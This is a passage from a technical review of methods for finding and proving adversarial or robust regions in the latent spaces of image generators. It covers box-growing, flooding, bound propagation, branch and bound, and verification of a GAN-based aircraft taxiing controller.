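(Hamdi and Ghanem print the f(b) in the second formula with a plus sign, but their derivation gives a minus.) The factor β, which they set to 0.0009, controls the weight of the slope. Even with an interval of 100 degrees and a score that changes by 0.1 per degree at the edge, the slope contributes only 0.0045, while the last term can be as large as 1. Until the score is almost zero, the method is practically the naive one without its penalty. Hamdi and Ghanem say that access to gradients improves the regions, but the one-dimensional formula suggests that most of the improvement came from removing the limit on width.

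### From edges to faces

With two parameters the box is a rectangle, and moving one edge adds a thin strip along a whole side. The derivative is therefore an integral along that side. For the naive method it is

∂L/∂b₁ = −∫f(b₁, v)dv + λ(b₁ − a₁),

where v runs from a₂ to b₂. Hamdi and Ghanem approximate the integral by the trapezoid rule, which multiplies the length of the side by the average score at its two ends. In n dimensions, each limit belongs to a face with 2ⁿ⁻¹ corners, and the integral over the face becomes

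(product of the other n − 1 widths) × (average score at the corners of the face).

They bound the error of the one-dimensional trapezoid rule over [a, b] by 𝕃(b − a)², where 𝕃 is the steepest slope of the score. The integral of a score between 0 and 1 always lies between 0 and b − a, so the bound is informative only if 𝕃(b − a) is below 1, that is, if the box is too narrow for the score to fall from 1 to 0 inside it.

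The penalty also behaves differently in higher dimensions. Take a box of equal widths w in a space where the score is 1 everywhere. Each edge then moves outwards in proportion to

wⁿ⁻¹ − λw.

For n = 1 this is zero at w = 1/λ, as before. For n = 2 it is (1 − λ)w, which is always positive when λ = 0.1, so the penalty no longer limits the box. For n = 8 it is negative when w is below 0.68 and positive above that, so small boxes collapse and large ones grow without limit. If every parameter runs from −1 to 1, a box would have to cover a third of each range before it grows. The paper's general formula also has the wrong sign on the penalty, although its formulas for one and two dimensions are correct.

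A penalty of c times the volume would avoid these problems. An edge would then stop moving where the average score on its face equals c, regardless of the box's width or number of dimensions.

### The experiment with two angles

Hamdi and Ghanem chose 100 shapes from ShapeNet, a large collection of 3D models, ten from each of ten classes such as bathtubs, chairs, cups and rifles. They varied the camera's azimuth over 360 degrees and its elevation from −10 to 90 degrees. They rendered the pictures with a differentiable renderer and scored them with four image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2015: AlexNet, VGG-11, ResNet50 and InceptionV3.

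Hamdi and Ghanem first mapped the whole space with one picture every three degrees in both directions, about 4,000 per shape. On these maps, InceptionV3's confidence is very high over large areas, but some of those areas contain traps where it suddenly collapses. The traps are more noticeable for complicated shapes such as chairs. When they averaged the maps over four classifiers, some traps remained. They suggest that ImageNet, the photo collection used to train all four, has few pictures from those angles. This is plausible, but they didn't count the photographs.

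They then grew robust boxes from four fixed starting points per shape, running each method for 800 steps. The black-box and white-box methods usually reached the same box from different starting points in the same region. To compare classifiers, they divided the average box volume by the volume of the whole space and called the result the semantic robustness volume ratio. They averaged over starting points, shapes, classes and all three methods.

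| Classifier | Robust volume ratio | Error rate on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 16.79% | 23.85% |
| VGG-11 | 9.72% | 30.98% |
| AlexNet | 8.87% | 43.45% |
| InceptionV3 | 7.92% | 22.55% |

The average box has the area of a square 78 degrees wide for ResNet50 and 53 degrees wide for InceptionV3. InceptionV3 is the most accurate of the four classifiers but has the smallest robust boxes, so Hamdi and Ghanem conclude that accuracy and semantic robustness should be measured separately.

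ResNet50's lead is less certain than it looks, because Hamdi and Ghanem accepted a test shape only if ResNet's average score for it over the whole space reached 0.1. This excluded shapes that ResNet recognised poorly but another classifier recognised well. This selection rule can't explain why InceptionV3 came behind AlexNet, but a gap of one percentage point may not mean much with four starting points per shape.

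All these experiments grow robust boxes. Replacing f with 1 − f gives the adversarial version, but the paper reports no results for it.

### Does the method scale?

At every step, the naive method needs the score at all 2ⁿ corners of the box. The white-box method also needs the gradient at each corner, and the black-box method also needs the score at the 2ⁿ corners of the outer box. Hamdi and Ghanem list these counts next to Nⁿ for a grid. The box counts are per step, so the next table multiplies them by 800.

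| n | Grid with 180 values per axis | Corners of the box | Naive method, 800 steps | Black-box method, 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32,400 | 4 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| 8 | 1.1×10¹⁸ | 256 | 204,800 | 409,600 |
| 10 | 3.6×10²² | 1,024 | 819,200 | 1.6 million |
| 30 | 5×10⁶⁷ | 1.1×10⁹ | 8.6×10¹¹ | 1.7×10¹² |
| 512 | 5×10¹¹⁵⁴ | 1.3×10¹⁵⁴ | 1.1×10¹⁵⁷ | 2.1×10¹⁵⁷ |

In eight dimensions, growing a box requires far fewer pictures than a grid, and a fast renderer can feasibly produce the 205,000 needed. But each extra parameter doubles the number of pictures. At a hundred pictures a second, a single step in 30 dimensions would take four months. In the 512-dimensional latent space of the toy problem, the method could not complete one step. The paper's main text describes the method as one that "scales well with increasing dimensionality", which is true compared with a grid, but according to the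 supplement the computation still increases exponentially with dimension.

Hamdi and Ghanem, however, claimed that growing boxes takes less computation than sampling methods such as BBGAN, and they don't compare the two. BBGAN uses 20,000 random settings per class, a tenth of what the naive method would need for one eight-dimensional box. The tasks differ, but these figures don't support the claim.

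In the only space the researchers tested, growing boxes can take more computation than mapping the whole space on a grid. Growing boxes with all three methods from four starting points takes 51,200 forward passes per shape and classifier if every step renders new pictures, while the complete map took about 4,000. The researchers say they chose two parameters partly because the results are easier to check and display, and partly because the computation grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

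A fixed step size also works poorly, because the derivative for one edge contains the product of the other n − 1 widths. In eight dimensions, this product is about 0.008 if every width is 0.5 and ten million if every width is 10, so the edges either barely move or jump out of the space. Dividing the derivative by the volume of the box would remove most of this effect.

### What the corners miss

In one dimension, an edge moving outwards has to cross any trap in its path, so it will land in the trap unless the trap is narrower than a single step. In two dimensions, a box can grow around a trap. Suppose a round trap, 20 degrees across, begins 20 degrees to the right of the starting point. If all four sides move outwards at the same speed, the right-hand corners are 20 degrees above and below the starting point when the right side reaches the trap, so they pass it without touching it. A final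 box 80 degrees wide would contain the whole trap. Since the trap fills only 5% of the box, the average score could still be 0.95, and the box might even meet the formal definition of a robust region. Hamdi and Ghanem warn about this kind of failure.

A box can also stop growing too early because of its corners, which lie farther from the centre than almost all its other points. If an adversarial region is a ball of radius R and the box is a cube around the same centre, the corners leave the ball when the cube's half-width reaches R/√n. A cube √3 times as wide still has about half of its points in the ball and, in eight dimensions, has 81 times the volume.

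The sides of the box are always parallel to the axes, which suits camera angles better than latent coordinates. If w in the toy problem lay along one coordinate, the adversarial set would itself be a box, unlimited in the other 511 directions. If w is instead spread evenly over all 512 coordinates, a box inside the adversarial set can touch the boundary only at a corner. A cube centred on a typical failure, where w·z is 5.19, can then extend only 0.0084 in each direction before a corner crosses the boundary.

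Letting each edge move separately helps a great deal here. *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle guided Numerical Optimization* (2023) makes the same argument for pixels, because the closest decision boundary limits every input if all of them may change by the same amount. In the toy problem, a box that extends from the failing point only in the direction that raises w·z can grow indefinitely without leaving the adversarial set. But when the box is 1 wide in every coordinate, w·z at its centre is about 16.5, where the prior has almost no mass. A large box may therefore contain hardly any of the failures that are likely under a Gaussian prior. Weighting the integral by the prior density would correct this.

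### Sampling the faces

The number of queries grows exponentially with the dimension n because of the trapezoid rule, which a tester could replace. Each edge requires only the average score over its face, which random points can estimate. With m points per face, the standard error is at most 0.5/√m, regardless of n. Sampling ten points on each of the 2n faces takes 160 queries per step in eight dimensions, fewer than the 256 corners, and 10,240 in 512 dimensions. Over 800 steps, the 512-dimensional case takes 8.2 million queries, which is more than blind sampling needs to find a failure in the toy problem but no longer impossible.

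Sampling random corners takes even fewer queries. Every corner lies on n of the 2n faces, so 20 random corners give about ten scores for each face, in any number of dimensions. Eight hundred steps then take 16,000 queries. However, these estimates approximate the average over the corners, which has the bias described above, rather than the average over the whole face.

Neither change shows what is inside the box, but sampling random points from the finished box can. If a trap fills 5% of the box, 60 points have about a 95% chance of hitting it at least once.

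Gibson and colleagues tested an independent check of this kind in ATLAS, which uses reserved random points to correct its model. On the 100-dimensional Rastrigin function, the model recovered 0.2% of the adversarial set without these points and 20.3% when they took up 50 of the 650 queries. However, the share of its positive predictions that were correct fell from 94.6% to 54.0%.

### Flooding instead of boxes

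*Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models* (Ruiz, Kortylewski et al., 2021) follows a region's actual shape. The method places a grid around a known failure and tests its 2n nearest neighbours, one step up and one step down in each of the n parameters. Whenever a neighbour also fails, the method tests that point's neighbours too, and it stops when every failure's neighbours have been tested. The resulting region can have any shape, including holes, so a trap inside it would show up as a hole if the trap is wider than the grid spacing.

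The amount of computation depends on how many grid points the region contains. A region ten points wide in every direction contains 100 points with two parameters and 100 million with eight. In the toy problem, with a spacing of 0.1 and a start at w·z = 5.1, all 1,024 neighbours of the starting point fail. So do all the points two and three steps away, about 179 million in total, all within 0.3 of the start.

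Ruiz and colleagues tested whether face recognition networks match two renderings of the same artificial face, one from the front and one from another angle. To find single failures, they varied 62 parameters for shape, skin texture and pose, and trained a Gaussian distribution to produce settings with poor results. For one network, 51 of 100 runs found a failure, while 1,000 settings drawn uniformly at random contained only one. To map the area around a failure by flooding, they varied just two parameters. Only one of the four networks had an adversarial region in that small space, so there is little evidence that failures usually lie in connected regions.

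Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, keep the box but avoid checking its corners one by one. They run an ordinary attack many times, fit a box around the failures it finds, and shrink the box until it contains only failures. To decide which edges to move, they use a linear function that is a guaranteed lower bound on the wrong class's lead over its rivals throughout the box. A linear function takes its lowest value over a box at the corner where each coordinate is at its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and at its upper limit if it is negative, so they only need to evaluate the function at that corner instead of checking all 2ⁿ.

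Dimitrov and colleagues also tried shrinking every side of the box by the same amount, which was fast but left small boxes. Moving each edge separately worked better. For boxes over thousands of pixel values, they maximised the sum of the widths, which allowed a few pixels to become fixed while most kept a wide range. For boxes over a few geometric parameters, they maximised the logarithm of the volume instead, which kept the widths roughly equal. Finding a box of pixel values this way took about two minutes on one classifier of small colour photographs.

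## Proving that a whole latent region is adversarial or safe

Random points from a finished box can show that most of it fails, but certainty about every point requires a proof. Random points can easily miss a small pocket where the model is right. Dimitrov and colleagues used a sampling method to build 24 boxes of rotation, scaling and shearing settings in which a digit classifier failed 95.5% of the time on average. In each box, they then examined the corner nearest the original picture, a sub-box a tenth as wide in each of the three parameters. The failure rate was below 50% in 14 of the 24 corners and 0% in nine. Such a corner fills a thousandth of its box, so 60 random points would miss it about 94% of the time.

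### Output bounds and region bounds

The tester chooses region bounds, which are the lower and upper edges of a box in latent space. A verifier is a program that takes these bounds and computes output bounds, which are proven limits on the network's output anywhere inside the box.

A verifier can prove that a whole box is adversarial by finding one wrong class t whose logit (the network's output before conversion to a probability) exceeds that of the correct class y everywhere in the box. This requires a positive lower bound on t's logit minus y's. To prove the box safe, the verifier needs a positive lower bound on y's logit minus each other class's logit. If it can prove neither, the box may contain both adversarial and safe points, or the bounds may be too loose.

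The generator and the classifier together form one large network. Its inputs are the n latent coordinates, and the picture is one of its hidden layers.

### Intervals and lines

Interval propagation replaces each layer's input and output values with ranges. Suppose a layer computes Wx + b, and its input ranges have centres c and half-widths r. Its output ranges then have centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For the common activation function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), the method applies the function to each end of the range.

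Take two latent coordinates, each between −1 and 1, and the function

g = ReLU(z₁ + z₂) + ReLU(z₁ − z₂).

Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU is at most 2 and the interval bound on g is 4. The true maximum is 2, because g equals 2z₁ when both sums are positive and equals the positive sum when only one is. The interval bound is too high because it uses z₂ = 1 in the first term and z₂ = −1 in the second.

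Linear bound propagation avoids some of this error by keeping track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. If x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

for any α between 0 and 1. In the example the upper line is (x + 2)/2. Adding the two lines gives g ≤ z₁ + 2, because z₂ cancels, so g is at most 3.

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, describe how this works in a deep network. The verifier starts at the output and replaces each ReLU with a suitable line, layer by layer, until a linear function a·z + d of the inputs remains. Its lowest value over a box with centre c and half-widths r is

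a·c + d − Σ|a_i|r_i.

Marzari and colleagues also give the example of a small network with two inputs and two hidden layers. Computing with intervals gives an output range of −56 to 32, while the exact range is −33 to 18.9.

A tester who bounds the picture first and then passes only the pixel ranges to the classifier loses information about how the pixels vary together. If moving a lamp brightens one side of a face and darkens the other, separate pixel ranges also allow both sides to be bright. Linear bounds computed through the generator and classifier together can keep some of this information.

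### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can divide the problem and bound each part separately. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Compute bounds for the current subproblem. If they prove the claim, close it.
2. Otherwise, test the counterexample that the bounds suggest. If it's real, the claim is false and the search ends.
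3. If it's a false alarm, split the subproblem in two and return to step 1 for each half.

For a claim that a whole box is adversarial, a counterexample is a picture that the model classifies correctly.

How much a split tightens the bound depends on which coordinate is cut. In the example, cutting the square at z₂ = 0 lowers the interval bound from 4 to 3, because in each half one of the two sums is at most 1. Cutting it at z₁ = 0 does not lower the bound, because the half with positive z₁ still has a bound of 4. Dividing the range of z₂ into k equal strips gives a bound of 2 + 2/k, so proving that g is at most 2.1 takes 20 strips.

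The verifier can also split on a neuron by treating positive and negative inputs to its ReLU as separate cases. The example has two neurons, which gives four cases. g is linear in each case, so four simple calculations prove that its maximum is exactly 2.

Fukuda and colleagues also change the order in which the program visits subproblems, favouring those it has already split many times and those whose bounds are furthest from a proof. On 552 problems with small image classifiers, their verifier was up to 15.2 times as fast as existing ones for handwritten digits and up to 24.7 times as fast for small colour photographs. A better order helps most when a counterexample exists, because proving a true claim requires the verifier to close every subproblem, whatever the order.

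### The cost of more dimensions

One interval pass takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the network. Extra latent coordinates enlarge only the first layer, so a pass is fast even for n = 512.

The bounds, however, become looser. For example, one layer might multiply z by a 512 × 512 matrix with perpendicular rows and entries of ±1/√512, and the next might multiply the result by the matrix's transpose, which restores z. Intervals of half-width r grow to 22.6r after the first layer and 512r after the second, although the true half-width after both layers is still r. With two coordinates instead of 512, the final half-width would be only 2r. Linear bounds are exact here because they combine the matrices before computing any range, but they too lose accuracy at every ReLU whose input can have either sign.

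Splitting can tighten loose bounds, but the number of parts may be enormous. Halving every axis once gives 16 boxes for n = 4 and about 10¹⁵⁴ for n = 512. Splitting on neurons avoids this direct dependence on n, but k undecided neurons can still produce 2ᵏ cases. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) note in *Out of the Shadows* that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks and that the number of subproblems can grow exponentially. Exponential growth is the worst case, and many branches close early in practice.

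### Regions proven adversarial throughout

PARADE, Dimitrov and colleagues' program, shrinks a box around known failures gradually, without needing a proof at every step. If the current lower bound on the wrong class's lead is −10, the program may shrink the box only until the same linear function is at least −6.5. It then computes new bounds, which are usually tighter because the box is smaller. Shrinking the box until the first bound reached zero would also produce a proven box, but often a needlessly small one.

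PARADE was tested on pixel perturbations, so the search has one dimension per pixel value, which makes 784 for a digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. The table compares PARADE with shrinking all sides of the region equally. A region counted only if it contained more than 1,000 images, and the sizes are medians.

| Classifier | Neurons | Proven, equal shrinking | Proven, PARADE | Images per region, equal shrinking | Images per region, PARADE |
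|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1,610 | 41 of 53 | 53 of 53 | 10²⁴ | 10¹²¹ |
| Digits, small convolutional | 3,604 | 31 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 10³³⁹ | 10⁴⁹⁴ |
| Digits, large convolutional | 48,064 | 15 of 29 | 28 of 29 | 10⁹ | 10¹³⁷ |
| Photographs, small convolutional | 4,852 | 28 of 44 | 44 of 44 | 10³⁶⁰ | 10⁴⁸⁶ |
| Photographs, large convolutional | 62,464 | 26 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 10³⁸⁰ | 10⁵⁷³ |

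PARADE also worked with three or four geometric parameters, such as rotation, scaling and brightness. It proved 356 of 392 regions. A baseline that split the starting box into more pieces without shrinking them proved 33 in similar time. Average times ranged from about 6 to 25 minutes per region. In so few dimensions, PARADE needed only two pieces per box.

A region of 10⁵⁷³ images allows an average of only about 1.5 brightness levels for each of the 3,072 pixel values. The attack allowed changes of up to 0.008, which gives each value about five of the usual 256 levels, or about 10²¹⁴⁷ images in total. The proven region therefore contains about one in 10¹⁵⁷⁴ of the images that the attack could reach.

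### How little a box can hold

The same thing happens in the toy problem. Let w be spread evenly over all 512 coordinates, and centre a cube at 6w, one unit beyond the boundary. If the cube has half-width r, the lowest value of w·z inside it is

6 − r√512.

This is at least 5 when r is at most 1/√512, or about 0.044. The bounds are exact here, so no verifier could prove that a larger cube around that point is adversarial. A random draw has a 3.4% chance of landing in the cube's range on any one axis and about a 10⁻⁷⁵² chance of doing so on all 512, whereas the whole adversarial set has a probability of 2.9×10⁻⁷.

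A better choice is the box in which every coordinate runs from 5/√512, about 0.22, to infinity. Its volume is infinite, but its prior probability is only about 10⁻¹⁹⁷. No axis-aligned box that fits inside the adversarial set has a higher probability, so covering the set would take at least 10¹⁹⁰ such boxes.

Volume is therefore a poor measure of a region in high dimension. The first box has a volume of about 10⁻⁵³⁹ and the second has infinite volume, but a tester sampling from the prior would never draw a point from either. The region's prior probability is a better measure, especially as a share of the failure probability p.

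The problem is the shape of the region, since proofs about a linear score are easy. PARADE can also cut polyhedra, whose flat sides can be slanted, from the starting box. These polyhedra always contain the box it has already proven. In the toy problem, one slanted side would be enough.

### Enclosing every failure

PARADE approximates the adversarial set from within. Koller and colleagues approximate it from outside, by discarding inputs that they can prove safe.

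Koller and colleagues represent a set as a zonotope, which is a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with each weight between −1 and 1. As the set passes through the network, the vectors change but the input weights remain, and new weights are added for approximation errors. A condition on the output therefore becomes a linear condition on the input weights. Inputs that violate this condition can't be unsafe, so the program removes them and computes new bounds for the rest. The paper calls the space of weights a latent space, but it is unrelated to the latent space of an image generator.

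In the two-coordinate example, suppose that values of g of at least 2.5 are unsafe. The linear bound g ≤ z₁ + 2 shows that z₁ must then be at least 0.5, so the verifier can discard three quarters of the square. In what remains, both sums lie between −0.5 and 2, and the new upper lines give

g ≤ 1.6z₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

Two passes have proved that no unsafe input exists, without any splitting.

Koller and colleagues combined this refinement with branch and bound. It reduced the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652 on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, and from 4,402 to 1,529 on sentence classifiers. Each iteration took longer, but the longest verification time still fell from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds on the collision-avoidance networks and from 19.9 to 12.4 seconds on the sentence classifiers.

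In the toy problem, a tester could start with the cube from −6 to 6 on every axis, which contains all but about one in a million draws. One pass would return exactly the part of the cube where w·z is at least 5. With a real classifier, the bounds over such a large cube would probably be too loose to discard anything. If the method works, the prior probability of the enclosure is an upper limit on p within the starting box, just as the probability of a proven adversarial region is a lower limit.

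### Lines through a latent space

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, restrict the region to a line segment between two latent vectors. For example, they encode a photograph of a face and its mirror image, and the pictures decoded from points between them show the head turning. They then check whether a second network recognises the same attributes, such as "bald" or "young", at every point on the segment.

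A linear layer turns a segment into another segment. A ReLU layer bends it wherever a neuron crosses zero, so the exact result is a chain of shorter segments. This chain can grow until it exhausts the computer's memory, so Mirman and colleagues' program, ApproxLine, replaces some runs of short neighbouring segments with boxes and carries both segments and boxes forward. It also records what share of the original segment each piece represents, which gives proven bounds on the share of pictures with a given attribute.

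The latent spaces had 32 or 64 dimensions, the decoder had 74,128 neurons and the attribute detector had 24,676. On 100 pairs of celebrity photographs, ApproxLine's lower and upper bounds were less than 0.002 apart on average, and it took under 30 seconds. The exact method often ran out of memory, and random sampling often hit the 60-second limit before reaching the same precision at 99.99% confidence. As the head turned, at least 32 of 40 attributes provably stayed the same. In a test that added a moustache, the detector's answer about "no beard" was consistent on 83.522% to 83.528% of the segment.

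A fast method based on zonotopes proved nothing on the faces, and two more precise methods proved nothing on handwritten digits. Mirman and colleagues explain that any convex set containing the two endpoint images must also contain their pixel average, a meaningless blend of two faces. The verifier must then prove the claim for that blend too.

*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) takes a similar approach. It first retrains the generator slightly so that features vary independently and continuously as z changes. All versions of a picture with one feature changed then lie on a segment, which the verifier follows through the generator and classifier.

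Only one number varies along a line segment, so adding latent dimensions hardly increases the computation. But a segment has probability zero under the prior, so these proofs can show that one specific change is harmless without bounding the probability of failure in the surrounding space.

### A generator in the control loop

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) prove a property of a region with positive volume by keeping the number of inputs small. Their controller steers a taxiing aircraft using pictures from a camera on its wing. They trained a GAN to produce these pictures from the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two latent coordinates for variations such as the visibility of the centreline dashes. Each picture has 8 by 16 pixels, so connecting the generator to the controller gives a combined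 network with four inputs instead of 128.

Most verifiers can't handle the convolutional layers that image generators normally use. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to imitate a convolutional generator. They divided position and heading into 128 ranges each, which gives 16,384 cells, and let the latent coordinates vary freely within every cell. Dividing all four inputs as finely would have produced 268 million cells.

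For each cell, branch and bound found the lowest and highest possible steering commands to within 0.0001. The program used these limits and the equations of motion to compute which cells the aircraft could reach next. An aircraft is provably safe if no chain of such steps takes it off the runway.

An aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees provably reaches a small area near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis is inconclusive for starts near the edge with the nose pointing outwards, where the aircraft probably has too little time to turn back.

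Katz and colleagues left out the outer part of the latent space, where the generator often produced flawed images. They kept values between −0.8 and 0.8 in each dimension, which is 64% of the square they had trained on. They report that the restriction hardly reduced how well the generator covered the training images.

### Sampled ranges and generated noise

Marzari and colleagues' method, PT-LiRPA, gives up some certainty to save computation. A verifier needs proven limits l and u on a neuron's input to draw the lines that bound its ReLU, and loose limits in early layers loosen all later bounds. PT-LiRPA instead estimates these limits by running random points from the region through the network.

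Sampling the ranges makes the proof's soundness probabilistic. When an ordinary verifier declares a region safe, no counterexample exists. With sampled ranges, the declaration holds only with a chosen confidence of at least 99%, because the sample may have missed an extreme value. A concrete counterexample still proves with certainty that the region is not safe. Marzari and colleagues report that the method certifies perturbations up to 3.31 and 2.26 times as large as those certified by two earlier probabilistic methods, and that it gives answers on competition problems where leading exact verifiers give none.

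Random sampling is especially likely to miss extreme values in high dimensions. In the toy problem, w·z can differ from its central value by up to 22.6r within a cube of half-width r, but ten thousand uniform samples typically reach only about 2.2r. Only a tiny fraction of the cube lies outside the sampled range, but an attacker can search for those points directly. Marzari and colleagues use extreme value theory to limit the possible error, so whether the 99% can be trusted in a large latent space depends on how well that theory fits the network.

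*Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which an encoder compresses a picture into a latent vector, a radio link transmits the vector, and a decoder and classifier process what arrives. The paper models an attacker who trains a generator to produce noise that disrupts many different messages while resembling ordinary interference.

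The program VSCAN first uses mixed integer programming, an exact optimisation method, to bound each coordinate of the noise, given a limit on the noise's power. It then runs existing verifiers on the complete chain of encoder, decoder and classifier. VSCAN proved 263 of 600 robustness claims.

VSCAN bounds each noise coordinate separately, so its box also contains noise that the generator can't produce. A proof is still valid, but a counterexample may be noise that this attacker could never send. Le and colleagues proved half of the claims with 16 latent dimensions, but with 64, nearly all ended in a successful attack or without an answer. They conclude that compact latent spaces are safer, though the result may partly reflect looser bounds. The power limit also applies to each coordinate, so at the same limit the noise vector can be twice as long in 64 dimensions as in 16.

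### Pictures the generator can't produce

The main objection to all these proofs is that they cover only what the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues' generator has four inputs, so its pictures form at most a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space. A real camera picture will almost never lie exactly on that surface, so strictly speaking the guarantee doesn't apply to real pictures.

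Katz and colleagues acknowledge this and measure the gap. For each training picture o, taken at a known position and heading s, they use a verifier to find the smallest distance to any generated picture,

min over z of ‖G(z, s) − o‖.

Their recall metric is the share of training pictures within a chosen distance. It clearly separated the generator they used from an alternative that had mode collapse and omitted large parts of the centreline dashes. But the training pictures all came from a simulator and from the same 200 metres of one runway, so good recall is little evidence about rain, night or another airport.

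A tester could also allow for the remaining distance between real and generated pictures. If every relevant camera picture lies within δ of a generated one, the verifier can add arbitrary pixel noise of size up to δ to the generator's output and repeat the proof. Katz and colleagues plan to combine generated variation with noise like this. The added noise would loosen the bounds, and the evidence that every relevant picture lies within δ would still come from a sample.

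Mirman and colleagues answer the objection differently. In their view, the proof is a test of the classifier if the tester trusts the generator, or of the generator if the tester trusts the classifier. A tester who trusts neither still learns whether the two are consistent with each other.

Without a generator, a tester can usually prove properties only for small pixel changes. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) finds no established way to describe mathematically the range of images a system may encounter in the real world. It describes joining a conditional GAN to the controller as the state of the art for this kind of verification.

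The objection is weaker against a proven adversarial region, because that proof depends only on the pictures in the region, while a safety proof fails if the generator omits a dangerous picture. But some pictures in the region may no longer show the intended class, in which case the model's answer may be right. No bound on the network's output can show whether they do, and a region of 10⁵⁷³ pictures is too large for people to check one by one.
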